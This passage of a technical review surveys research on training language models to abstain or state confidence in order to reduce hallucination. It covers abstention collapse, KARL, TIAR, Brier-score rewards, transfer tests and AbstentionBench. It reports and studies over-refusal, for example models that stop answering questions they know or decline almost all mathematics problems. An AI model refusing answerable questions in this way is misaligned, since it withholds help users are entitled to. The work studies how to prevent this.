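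In a larger group, the penalty can matter again, but only if the group contains correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, because a group with just two different rewards gives the same advantages whatever the size of those rewards. On questions between 50% and 82%, Che and colleagues find that the two effects balance at roughly one answer per group, so the group size determines how often the model abstains. Discarding groups in which every reward is equal and sampling new ones, a common fix for wasted samples, makes the collapse faster per training step and leaves it unchanged per sampled answer.

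### The collapse in real models

Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B with short questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. They built the training set so that answering everything would lose points. The model was right 15–35% of the time on four fifths of the questions and at least 90% of the time on the rest. The first token of every response had to be one of two symbols, for answering or refusing, which let them read the probability of answering directly. They did not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so that normalisation cannot explain the results.

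On 500 held-out questions of the easy kind, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was right 94–97% of the time throughout training, so training had not erased the answers.

In a control, the hard questions gave no reward signal and everything else stayed the same, including the KL penalty and the random numbers. The median on the easy questions stayed at 1.000 in all three runs, which is strong evidence that the hard questions had caused the model to stop answering the easy ones. At the end of the main runs, the reward gradient on a fixed batch was zero and the gradient of the KL penalty was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In the control, the reward gradient at the same step was 108.

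In a single run, the 7-billion-parameter version eventually recovered from this collapse. Before training, it was already fairly cautious, answering only 51% of the questions it could answer when it had the option of abstaining. It collapsed within ten steps, answered about 0.01% of the time for roughly 6,000 steps, and then recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900. Its median probability of answering ended at 1.0, but the mean was only 0.65, so it still abstained on some easy questions. The collapse is therefore not always permanent, but few developers would wait that long, and the main Binary RAR run lasted only 2,000 steps.

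### Repairs that keep abstention

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues at Tsinghua University, 2026) reports a similar failure with TruthRL's own ternary reward. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained with this reward on the short factual questions of Natural Questions with a batch size of 64, soon abstained on every question. The paper attributes this "abstention trap" to the mix of samples early in training. Most of the groups that could teach the model about abstaining contained only wrong answers and abstentions, and in such a group abstention always has a positive advantage.

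KARL's reward depends on whether any sampled answer in a group is correct. If at least one is, a correct answer earns 1, while a wrong answer and an abstention both earn −1. If none is, an abstention earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1. In the first of two training stages, half the questions use this reward. The other half give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a group with no correct answer provides no training signal there. In the second stage, every question uses the KARL reward, which turns many of the remaining errors into abstentions.

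The table shows results on Natural Questions as percentages of all questions, in the order correct, abstained, wrong.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | 23.0 / 32.5 / 44.5 |
| Correct answers rewarded only | 56.3 / 0.0 / 43.7 | 37.0 / 0.0 / 63.0 |
| Ternary reward | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5 | 11.9 / 83.0 / 5.1 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 40.6 / 16.7 | 26.3 / 49.5 / 24.2 |

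Training with KARL produced more correct answers and far fewer wrong ones than the untrained model gave, whereas training with the ternary reward reduced correct answers in both models. Gao and colleagues conclude that KARL strikes the better balance, based on a reliability score that penalises heavy abstention. If wrong answers are subtracted from correct ones, KARL scores higher than the ternary reward on Llama (26.0 to 23.4) but lower on Qwen (2.1 to 6.8), because Qwen's correct answers were 14 points higher with KARL and its wrong answers 19 points higher.

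That may follow from how KARL determines which questions a model can answer. It penalises abstention if even one sample is correct. With eight samples, for example, a model that is right 20% of the time would get at least one right in 83% of groups, so KARL would usually discourage it from abstaining.

Both stages matter. Trained with only the KARL reward from the start, Llama got 36.0% right and abstained on half the questions. When the first stage rewarded only correct answers, the model stopped abstaining, and the second stage could not reverse this because there were no abstentions to reward. After the mixed first stage, Llama was right on 62% of the questions it attempted, up from 41% before training. Groups without a correct answer were presumably rarer by then, which would make the second stage safer.

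*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ternary reward and adjusts only the advantage of abstentions. After the usual normalisation, it adds 1 − 2s to that advantage, where s is the share of attempted answers in the group that were correct. In the earlier birthday group, with one correct date, two wrong ones and an abstention, s is one third, so the abstention's advantage rises from 0.30 to 0.63. Changing the reward itself would also have changed the group's mean and weakened the signal from rare correct answers. That version lowered accuracy by 0.8 points in a direct comparison with the ternary reward.

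The gains from TIAR are small. It beat the plain ternary reward on 17 of the 31 parts of AbstentionBench, a collection of tests that include unanswerable questions. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about 72% of the time. Pan and colleagues report one training run of 20 steps for each model. TIAR also does not remove the cause of the collapse. In a group with one wrong answer and seven abstentions, it raises the advantage of each abstention from 0.38 to 1.38, and if all eight samples abstain, it has no effect.

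A third idea is to put the threshold in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this at ByteDance in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. For each training problem, they picked a random threshold t between 0 and 1, told the model what it was, and set the penalty for a wrong answer to match. If this worked, a user could change the threshold without retraining the model, which would remove the main practical advantage of stated confidence.

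Training a model to follow a confidence threshold given in the prompt failed in preliminary runs. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, trained on mathematics problems, abstained about equally often whatever the threshold, and it abstained too much even at a threshold of zero, where wrong answers carry no penalty. Wu and colleagues attribute this to noise from constantly changing thresholds. GRPO, which they used for these runs, normalises rewards within each group of answers, and this may have contributed. In a group containing only wrong answers and abstentions, thresholds of 5% and 95% produce identical advantages, so the model can't learn from that group to treat the two thresholds differently.

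### Why honest confidence scores best

After this failure, Wu and colleagues switched to stated confidence, which requires a reward that makes honesty the best policy. The usual choice is the Brier score. If the model reports a confidence c, and Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the penalty is (Y − c)². For a model that is right with probability q, the average penalty is

q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q)

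The second term doesn't depend on c, so the penalty is smallest when c equals q. A model that is right 60% of the time has an average penalty of 0.24 if it reports 60%, 0.33 if it reports 90% and 0.40 if it reports 100%. If the penalty were the distance between Y and c rather than its square, the same model would get the lowest average penalty by reporting 100%.

But the Brier score rewards only accurate confidence, not correct answers. The term q(1 − q) is zero both when the model is always right and when it is always wrong. On a question it gets right 30% of the time, a model that reports 30% confidence loses 0.21 on average, but it could reduce the loss to zero by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting 0%. Below 50%, any small drop in accuracy improves the score, as long as the reported confidence drops with it.

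A separate reward for correctness removes this incentive. If a correct answer earns an extra α points and the model reports its confidence honestly, its expected score is αq + 1 − q(1 − q). The table gives this score for different values of q.

| Chance of being right | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 0.79 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 1.81 | 2.71 |

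At α = 1, the score rises with accuracy, but its slope is zero when accuracy is zero, so training does little to improve the model on questions it always gets wrong. Che and colleagues therefore recommend an α above 1 and use 2 in their experiments.

Wu and colleagues reach the same kind of reward from the penalty for wrong answers. They first rescale the rule for a threshold t so that a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1, which leaves the best decision unchanged. A model that reports confidence c answers at every threshold up to c and abstains at every threshold above it. Averaging its reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

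2c · Y − c² = Y − (Y − c)²

This is the correctness reward minus the Brier penalty, with α = 1. Training confidence this way is therefore like giving the model the penalised exam at every threshold at once. Each answer affects the reported confidence at all of them, whereas a model that abstains gets no feedback on the answer it withheld.

### Results of training confidence

The best-known use of this reward is RLCR, which Damani, Puri and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). RLCR adds a Brier score on the model's reported confidence to an ordinary reward for correctness. According to Che and colleagues, the paper also proves that the reward is highest when the model is both accurate and calibrated. Wu and colleagues cite it as evidence that training for honest confidence does not have to reduce reasoning ability.

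Their own results support that, at least in mathematics. The table covers BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition-style problems. Calibration error is roughly the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, in percentage points. The last column is the probability that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, where 50% is no better than chance.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Correct ranked above wrong |
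|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, untrained | 29.1% | 63 | 72% |
| … trained for correctness only | 36.1% | 56 | 79% |
| … trained for correctness and confidence | 39.5% | 18 | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 16 | 71% |

Training for confidence did not reduce accuracy. Accuracy was 3 points higher than with ordinary training, but with only 100 problems that gain could be chance. The small model was better than GPT-5 at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, even though it solved far fewer problems. But wrong solutions to mathematics problems are mostly errors of reasoning. Wu and colleagues also tested the same model on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, where it got only 6% right. Its calibration error there fell from 82 to 46 points, which is still very large.

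In another version, the model gives each step of a solution its own confidence, so that an interface can highlight doubtful steps instead of hiding the whole solution. The training data mark only the final answer as right or wrong, so the method has to combine the steps' confidences into one number. Multiplying them works badly, because ten steps at 80% each give a reasonable 11% for a wrong solution even though each step is overconfident. Using the lowest confidence works better, because the model can then reach 11% only by giving at least one step a confidence that low. With this rule, the chance that a correct step received higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 62% to 79%.

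Che and colleagues also trained confidence on the mixture of questions that had caused the collapse. This time the model had to answer, and a small linear layer, called a probe, computed the confidence from the model's internal state after the question. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's confidence met an 82% cut-off on only 47% of a set of questions that it got right more than 90% of the time. Training raised this coverage to 78–81%, while accuracy rose from 43% to 69% and the Brier penalty fell from 0.27 to 0.22. The single run with a 7-billion-parameter model ended with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a penalty of 0.05.

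### Does the collapse threaten methods in use?

TruthRL is the obvious counterexample, because with documents its Llama model abstained on only 24% of CRAG questions and gained accuracy. Che and colleagues reply that TruthRL sets the penalty at 1, where the threshold is already 50%, so normalisation doesn't change it. They add that collapse requires a model that would lose points by answering everything, which is less likely when it can read documents. TruthRL's results are consistent with this, since the same model trained with a binary reward answered nearly everything and got 60% right, which would earn a positive score at a penalty of 1.

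The reply is weaker when the model answers without documents. The untrained Llama model was right on only 47% of its attempts, so answering everything would probably have lost points, but TruthRL's abstention rate in that setting rose only to 45%. Either the training questions did not meet the first condition, or another condition failed, possibly the form of the refusal. TruthRL's model abstains in ordinary sentences, while Che and colleagues tested only a forced choice between two symbols and say that free-form refusals remain untested.

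The KARL experiments show that the danger also exists outside that artificial set-up. At one batch size, the ternary reward made Llama abstain on every question in an ordinary set, and in the main results it raised Qwen's abstention rate to 83%. Jha and colleagues found that Granite's abstentions rose suddenly at a threshold of 50%. This also fits the first condition, since Granite had been right on slightly under half of its attempts. But it doesn't prove the mechanism, because confidence that hardly varied between questions would explain the rise equally well.

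The direct evidence for the mechanism is narrow. Che and colleagues trained two models, both from the Qwen2.5 family, on data designed to meet their first condition. Public leaderboards cannot show how often that condition holds, because they leave out how a model would have done on the questions it skipped. When AA-Omniscience launched in 2025 with a penalty of 1, only three of more than 36 frontier models scored above zero. Che and colleagues argue that training with this penalty would at first push the others towards collapse, but this assumes that each model abstains below a sharp confidence cut-off. The benchmark is also deliberately hard, and developers can train on easier questions.

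Easier questions help less when the penalty is large. A medical product that should answer only when it is more than 90% confident needs a penalty of 9, and then answering everything loses points unless the model is right on more than 90% of its training questions. A set that easy would contain few questions from which the model could learn to abstain. Training abstention as an action therefore carries the greatest risk of collapse in the uses that most need caution.

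Making a model's stated confidence match its chance of being correct is still an unsolved problem. Kumaran and colleagues (2026) found that reported confidence tracks a model's commitment to an answer more than the answer's correctness. A model that gives the same false birthday every time is fully committed to it, so if its confidence followed commitment, the false date would pass any confidence cut-off. Rewarding the model when its stated confidence matches real outcomes should weaken this link, but only if something inside the model distinguishes firm true beliefs from firm false ones. Abstention training depends on the same internal signal.

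Che and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and their probe avoids part of it by not relying on the model's output. A probe requires access to the model's internal state, which customers of a commercial model usually lack. Wu and colleagues show that training can make stated confidence informative in mathematics, but the error of 46 points on SimpleQA is too large for a 90% cut-off to mean much. For strict thresholds, training confidence and applying the cut-off afterwards looks safer than training abstention, provided the developer first checks the confidence on the kind of factual question the product will receive.

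## Do the gains hold on questions unlike the training data?

Users ask questions that no training set contains, so a model that hallucinates less on its training benchmark may not do so in a product. A distribution shift is a difference between the questions or settings used in training and those that come later. The new questions may cover other topics, have another format, be in another language, call for a long answer instead of a short one, or come in the middle of a conversation. The model may have had retrieved documents in training but not in use, or the reverse. Some questions also suggest a wrong answer or rest on a false premise.

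A model can handle one of these changes but not another. Most test sets combine several, which makes it hard to tell which change caused a failure.

### New topics

Mask-DPO's main test used new topics, but its questions came from the same collection as the training set, ANAH. To test a larger shift from the training data, Gu and colleagues asked the trained model to write 183 biographies, a task it had not been trained on. The table compares facts per biography for Mask-DPO and Tian and colleagues' earlier DPO method, using the same base model.

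| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Correct facts | False facts | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.8 | 31.6 | 30.3% |
| Tian and colleagues' method | 15.9 | 24.0 | 38.0% |
| Mask-DPO | 12.2 | 15.2 | 39.4% |

(The score is an average over biographies, so it need not equal the ratio of the average counts.)

FActScore rose by 9 points on the biographies, compared with 6 points on ANAH. But the biographies also lost 28% of their correct facts, while the number on ANAH hardly changed. The model became more precise on the biographies, the unfamiliar task, partly by saying less. It scored 1.4 points higher than the older method but gave nearly four fewer correct facts per biography.

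Gu and colleagues also compared adding topics with adding questions about the same topics. They trained on one third, two thirds or all of their data, cutting either the number of topics or the number of questions per topic. The scores are the share of sentences without hallucination on the ANAH test.

| Training questions | Fewer topics, three questions each | All 2,682 topics, fewer questions each |
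|---|---|---|
| 2,682 | 65.0% | 69.0% |
| 5,364 | 71.6% | 73.0% |
| 8,046 | 77.5% | 77.5% |

For a fixed number of questions, covering more topics scored higher by 4.0 points in the first comparison and 1.5 in the second. Both columns end with the same model, so the faster rise that Gu and colleagues stress when adding topics only reflects a lower starting score. The scores come from ANAH-v2 alone, which had shown a far larger gain from Mask-DPO than FActScore did, so the advantage of more topics might be small under another grader.

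In a further experiment, Gu and colleagues divided the training topics into those close to the test topics and those far from them, measuring distance by Llama's internal representations. Training on the near group gave a score of 73.4% and training on the far group gave 68.9%, while two random groups differed by only 0.6 points. They suggest that a model stores topics in a kind of network, where correcting one topic also adjusts its neighbours. That may explain the difference between the near and far groups, but training on the far group still raised the score by almost 20 points from 49.2%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from something more general, such as a habit of leaving out doubtful claims.

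Gu and colleagues argue that training changed the model's knowledge and not just the way it answers. When they sampled 256 answers per question and kept the best, the trained model still led the original by 94% to 81%. They reason that the gap should have closed if training had only made good answers more frequent. The gap did shrink, from 23 points with one sample to 13 with 256, and a model that makes fewer doubtful claims would keep some lead even if its knowledge hadn't changed.

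### New sets of questions

Wei and colleagues trained TruthRL only on questions from CRAG, then tested it on three other sets. Natural Questions (NQ) tests single facts, HotpotQA requires combining facts, and MuSiQue requires a chain of several steps. The cells give correct, abstained and wrong responses as percentages of all questions when the model was given no documents.

| Test set | Llama-3.1-8B, before | Llama-3.1-8B, after | Qwen2.5-7B, before | Qwen2.5-7B, after |
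|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 40.1 / 15.4 / 44.5 | 38.7 / 45.0 / 16.3 | 30.6 / 21.3 / 48.1 | 24.9 / 66.4 / 8.7 |
| NQ | 43.9 / 6.9 / 49.2 | 43.8 / 25.3 / 30.9 | 27.7 / 12.2 / 60.1 | 23.5 / 51.5 / 25.0 |
| HotpotQA | 34.0 / 12.1 / 53.9 | 33.2 / 47.9 / 18.9 | 24.6 / 14.7 / 60.7 | 22.5 / 64.8 / 12.7 |
| MuSiQue | 10.5 / 24.8 / 64.7 | 8.2 / 75.8 / 16.0 | 7.9 / 15.4 / 76.7 | 3.6 / 91.1 / 5.3 |

Wrong answers fell on every set. The drop was smallest on NQ, where Llama's errors fell by 37%, compared with 63% on CRAG and 65% on HotpotQA.

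Qwen's result on MuSiQue is harder to judge because the model abstained on 91% of the questions. Most of those abstentions were appropriate, since only 9% of its attempts before training were right, and about 17 in 18 of the answers it stopped giving were wrong. The model also withheld wrong answers more often than chance would predict. It got 3.6% of all questions right, compared with the 0.8% it would have got by withholding answers at random and attempting the same number of questions.

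But the model lost more than half of its correct answers, and only 40% of its remaining attempts were right, below the 50% threshold that its reward implies. With one point off for each error, it scores −1.7, so a model that never answered would score higher. The same Qwen model trained with a binary reward got 13.2% right and 84.8% wrong, so some of the questions could be answered. The model's caution carried over well to MuSiQue, but its ability to pick out answerable questions did so only in part.

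An abstention rate that is reasonable on a hard test can be a failure on an easier one. Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG and tested them on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. R-Tuning relabels questions the model cannot answer with "I don't know". The model trained this way abstained on 91% of the problems and solved 2%, though it had solved 83% before the training. The model trained with TruthRL solved 85%, and its wrong answers fell from 16% to 13%.

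Gao and colleagues found the same weakness in R-Tuning when they used different training data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on NQ and tested it on TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions). The cells again show correct, abstained and wrong responses.

| Training on NQ | TriviaQA | BioASQ | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 / 1.3 / 27.1 | 55.8 / 0.3 / 43.9 | 81.7 / 0.3 / 18.0 |
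| R-Tuning | 55.4 / 35.9 / 8.7 | 27.9 / 65.6 / 6.5 | 10.3 / 87.8 / 1.9 |
| Ternary reward | 61.4 / 32.3 / 6.3 | 39.0 / 57.0 / 4.0 | 71.9 / 18.1 / 10.0 |
| KARL | 67.9 / 23.5 / 8.6 | 57.7 / 32.8 / 9.5 | 80.0 / 9.1 / 10.9 |

Changing the question format hurt R-Tuning far more than changing the topic. Kang and colleagues found that models trained on "I don't know" labels learned to abstain whenever a question was unfamiliar. This may explain the difference, because a multiple-choice question might be unfamiliar to a model trained on open questions, even if the model could answer the same question in open form.

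The ternary reward held up better on the new format but made the model too cautious in biomedicine, where about three in ten of the answers it withheld were right. KARL kept the original accuracy on BioASQ and cut errors by 34 percentage points. Its advantage was smaller with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose error rate on BioASQ fell from 35% to 22%.

### With and without documents

TruthRL's gains also carried over to new question sets when the models had retrieved documents to read. Llama's wrong answers fell from 50.7% to 24.9% on NQ and from 49.0% to 14.9% on HotpotQA, while its correct answers rose by 8 to 9 points on both. On MuSiQue, its wrong answers fell from 73.0% to 15.9%, and its correct answers rose from 12.5% to 15.0%.

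These comparisons keep the setting the same before and after training, so they don't isolate what happens when a model is trained with documents and then has to answer without them, as it would if a search failed. The model might learn to abstain when documents are missing, or it might answer from memory as confidently as it learned to answer with documents.

### Questions that suggest an answer

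Guessing is easy when a question names the possible answers, as in "Which is larger, A or B?" Wei and colleagues tested TruthRL on such questions from CRAG. Wrong answers fell from 39.8% to 16.5%, while abstentions rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%, so most of the drop came from more correct answers. R-Tuning raised wrong answers slightly, to 43.7%.

The test is fairly narrow. It used about 100 questions, judging by the percentages, and they came from the same benchmark as the training data. Also, a question that names two candidates has a right answer, unlike one with a false premise.

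### Problems with no solution

Abstaining because a fact is unknown is different from noticing that a question has no answer. No amount of knowledge is enough to solve a problem that leaves out necessary information. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) studied how training on mathematics affects a model's response to such problems.

The researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini make some of 40,307 competition problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a condition, making it vague or removing the question itself. In one problem, somebody writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. In the original, the numbers start at 1, so the erased number must be 7. Without that condition, 7, 21, 37 and 40 all fit. A model trained in the ordinary way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

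Researchers trained four open models with reinforcement learning, instructing them in every prompt to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. A correct solution earned a reward of 1, as did "I don't know" on an unanswerable problem. Any other response earned 0. In the ordinary run, every training problem had a solution, so "I don't know" always earned 0. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of the unanswerable word problems in a test set called UMWP before training, but only 8% afterwards. Refusals fell for all four models on all three test sets of unanswerable problems.

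In a second run, unanswerable versions replaced 10% of the training problems. Each cell below shows the result of the ordinary run, then that of the second run.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable word problems declined | 1% → 81% | 8% → 85% | 0% → 79% | 0% → 4% |
| Unanswerable factual questions declined | 1% → 94% | 9% → 99% | 1% → 70% | 16% → 35% |
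| GSM8K problems solved | 90% → 88% | 90% → 85% | 83% → 79% | 80% → 80% |
| AMC 2023 competition problems solved | 55% → 47% | 57% → 50% | 15% → 12% | 57% → 47% |

The mixture restored refusals in the three larger models but lowered their GSM8K scores by 2 to 5 points. The smallest model needed a 30% mixture to learn to refuse.

Larger shares of unanswerable problems cost more, and the reward explains why. Suppose a model cannot tell which problems are unanswerable. If their share is u and the model solves a fraction s of the others, answering earns (1 − u)s on average and abstaining earns u. Abstaining is better when

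s < u / (1 − u)

With 10% unanswerable problems, the model gains from abstaining only on problems it would solve less than 11% of the time. That limit rises to 43% with 30% unanswerable problems and to 100% with 50%, where the model gains from abstaining on every problem it can't identify as solvable. With the 50% mix, average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama.

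The result on factual questions is the most striking, because the models were trained only on mathematics. The questions came from SelfAware, which includes questions such as where all aliens are located. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge, but none of the factual questions they tested had answers. A model that had learned to decline everything except mathematics would score 100% on this test, and R-Tuning's results on GSM8K show that models can learn to decline too much. Testing the same models on TriviaQA, whose questions have answers, would show whether that happened here.

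### Many kinds of unanswerable question

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, covered a much wider range. They combined 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions, which they sorted into six kinds:

- questions whose answer nobody knows
- questions with a false premise
- questions whose answer has changed since the model's training
- questions that depend on personal opinion
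- questions whose context lacks a necessary detail
- questions whose intent is unclear

One example question is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, with the dog's weight left out. A response counts as an abstention if it avoids a definite answer, for example by asking for the weight or pointing out that it is missing. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct judges the responses, and its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a sample. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the tested model abstains.

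The 20 models tested were from 2024 and early 2025. Their abstention recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Larger models did little better than small ones. More accurate models weren't reliably better at abstaining either, and on questions with outdated answers they abstained less.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that training for reasoning made models worse at abstaining. They compared DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 with the models they were built from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B respectively. Abstention fell by 24% on average, and it fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects of the reasoning training. Allowing more reasoning tokens raised the models' accuracy but generally reduced abstention further. A carefully written system prompt helped, though the researchers doubt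 that it addresses the cause.

Both of those models learned by imitating written-out reasoning, so they aren't a direct test of reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, an open model, allows a direct test because its developers published a version after each stage of training. The last stage, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, reduced abstention, which agrees with Shi and colleagues' result.

The reasoning models sometimes wrote that information was missing but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have an internal signal that a problem cannot be solved but fail to abstain. If so, training may only have to make the final answer reflect that signal, which would help explain how a tenth of the training data could restore refusals so quickly.

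### Newer models on the same benchmark

In 2026, Pan and colleagues used AbstentionBench to test models trained on 656 CRAG questions. CRAG questions all have answers, so this tests whether learning to abstain on unknown facts carries over to questions that nobody could answer. The results don't include an untrained model, so they can't show whether it does. However, the base model mattered more than the training method. On questions with false premises, five methods gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a recall of 46–47%, while the same five gave the newer Qwen3-8B 71–90%. On unanswerable word problems, recall was 61–66% for Llama and 93–98% for Qwen. Qwen3-8B is trained to reason, so reasoning training doesn't necessarily leave a model unable to abstain.

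They also tested three commercial models from late 2025 on a smaller sample, with about 50 unanswerable questions in most sets. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 abstained on 62–68% of the unanswerable word problems and 56–67% of the false premises. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 73% of the outdated questions labelled unanswerable, GPT-5.2 on 36% and Gemini 3 on 20%. Some of those low figures may be unfair, because the benchmark treats a question as unanswerable if its answer changed after the models' training data end. If a label is old, a newer model that knows the new answer would be marked wrong for giving it.

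### Long answers, conversations and other languages

TruthRL and KARL train models on short questions and test them on questions that also have short final answers. Gao and colleagues say that a reward with only three outcomes is less suited to long answers. The best evidence of transfer in the opposite direction comes from Binary RAR, which trained models on requests from ordinary conversations and still reduced wrong answers on short factual questions.

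AbstentionBench contains only single questions, so Pan and colleagues did not test conversations. In a conversation, a good response to a vague question may be to ask what the user means, but a reward based only on "correct", "wrong" and "I don't know" gives no credit for asking. The model's earlier mistakes also stay in the conversation, so one false claim may lead to others.

The tests of TruthRL, KARL, TIAR and the mathematics mixture were all in English. A model may recall a fact in English but not in Swahili. Training the model in English to abstain would then help Swahili speakers only if it learns to abstain based on its own uncertainty and not on the wording of the question.

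### What a convincing test needs

The test questions should come from a source that played no part in training, and each comparison should ideally change only one thing. To measure the effect of documents, for example, researchers should ask the same trained model the same questions with and without them. Tests with unanswerable questions should also include answerable ones on the same subjects, so that a model can't score well by refusing everything.

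The grader used for evaluation should differ from the one used in training. Gao and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for both, and Pan and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for both. Gu and colleagues used a different grader, FActScore, to evaluate the biographies.

The comparison also needs a control model that had the same training without the intervention. Wei and colleagues' binary-reward model and Shi and colleagues' run without unanswerable problems are such controls. For Mask-DPO, Gu and colleagues did not report biography results for ordinary DPO trained on the same data, so part of the gain on biographies may come from preference training in general.

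Finally, the models should answer the same share of questions. On BioASQ, the model trained with the ternary reward attempted 43% of the questions and got 9% of those wrong, while KARL attempted 67% and got 14% of those wrong. KARL's extra attempts were probably on harder questions, so the two error rates don't show which model judges its own knowledge better. The comparison should also include the model before training. Wei and colleagues found that taking a majority vote over more samples made the original Llama more accurate on CRAG, with more abstentions and fewer errors. Researchers could rank each model's answers by how often repeated samples agree, keep the top 40% from every model, and compare the errors that remain.

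## What the gains cost in correct answers, detail and other skills

A model can lower its hallucination rate by answering fewer questions. Before TruthRL training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 30.6% of CRAG questions correctly and 48.1% incorrectly without documents to consult. Randomly withholding 82% of its answers would reduce wrong answers to about 8.7% of all questions, the rate Wei and colleagues report after training the same model with TruthRL. It would also remove about 82% of the correct answers. A lower hallucination rate is therefore not enough to show that a model has become more truthful without a count of the correct answers lost.

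TruthRL passes this test easily. Random deletion would have left 5.5% of the questions answered correctly, whereas the trained model got 24.9% right. A harder test would be to compare it with discarding the answers in which the untrained model has least confidence. Wei and colleagues did not run this comparison, but they grouped the untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers by confidence. Wrong answers made up a large part of every group, including the most confident, so a confidence cut-off would have missed many of them.

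### Correct answers lost for each error removed

If a wrong answer costs p times what a correct answer earns, training that gives up some correct answers to remove errors pays when

p > (correct answers lost) / (errors removed)

Qwen's rate of correct answers fell by 5.7 points and its error rate fell by 39.4 points. If a correct answer scores 1, this change raises the total score when the penalty for an error is more than 0.14. Deleting answers at random would raise it only when the penalty is above 0.64. The table gives the same calculation for both main models on CRAG. "Accuracy only" means the same training with the binary reward.

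| Model trained with TruthRL | Compared with | Correct | Wrong | Pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no documents | Before training | −5.7 | −39.4 | 0.14 |
| Qwen, no documents | Accuracy only | −10.4 | −55.8 | 0.19 |
| Llama, no documents | Before training | −1.4 | −28.2 | 0.05 |
| Llama, no documents | Accuracy only | −4.1 | −40.9 | 0.10 |
| Qwen, documents | Before training | +1.4 | −21.1 | 0 |
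| Qwen, documents | Accuracy only | −3.3 | −28.0 | 0.12 |
| Llama, documents | Before training | +7.8 | −24.1 | 0 |
| Llama, documents | Accuracy only | −3.7 | −20.1 | 0.18 |

When the model is given documents, TruthRL appears not to reduce the number of correct answers compared with the untrained model, but it does compared with accuracy-only training. A company deciding whether to replace the model it already uses should compare against that model, while a developer choosing a reward should compare against accuracy-only training, because those two runs differ only in the score for an abstention.

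Training with TruthRL lost more correct answers for each error avoided on some question sets that the models had not trained on. On HotpotQA with documents, the Llama model trained with TruthRL got 10.6 points fewer right than the accuracy-only model and 22.1 points fewer wrong. That trade is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is at least 0.48 times the credit for a right one. On Natural Questions, the threshold is 0.37. Both penalties are still modest, but they are at least twice the one for CRAG.

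R-Tuning does much worse. Without documents, it removed 26.2 points of errors from Qwen's answers on CRAG but also 16.1 points of correct answers. That is 0.61 correct answers lost per error removed, barely better than deleting answers at random. Llama lost 2.9 correct answers per error removed, compared with 0.9 for random deletion.

### Forgotten or withheld?

A model may give fewer correct answers after training because the training damaged its knowledge or because it now declines to answer questions it could get right. To distinguish these causes, Chen, Asai and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B the same questions before and after training with Binary RAR, using one prompt that allowed "I don't know" and another that required a best guess.

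When the model had to guess, its accuracy barely changed, from 20.2% to 20.6% on PopQA and from 48.2% to 48.8% on GPQA. It had kept the knowledge, so a user who wants a guess can still ask for one. When it could abstain, it did so on 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA questions. The published shares imply that this lowered correct answers by about 2.4 points and errors by 44.4 points on PopQA, and correct answers by 4.6 points and errors by 21.7 on GPQA. If a correct answer earns one point and an abstention earns zero, the trade breaks even when each error loses 0.05 points on PopQA or 0.21 on GPQA.

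Some abstentions have little to do with what a model knows. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) collected questions on which models chose an "Unknown" option, then asked the same questions without that option. The models got about 66% right, compared with 50% expected by chance. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, the models knew about a third of the answers. When asked to explain their abstentions, they attributed at least 94.6% of them to the question being unanswerable.

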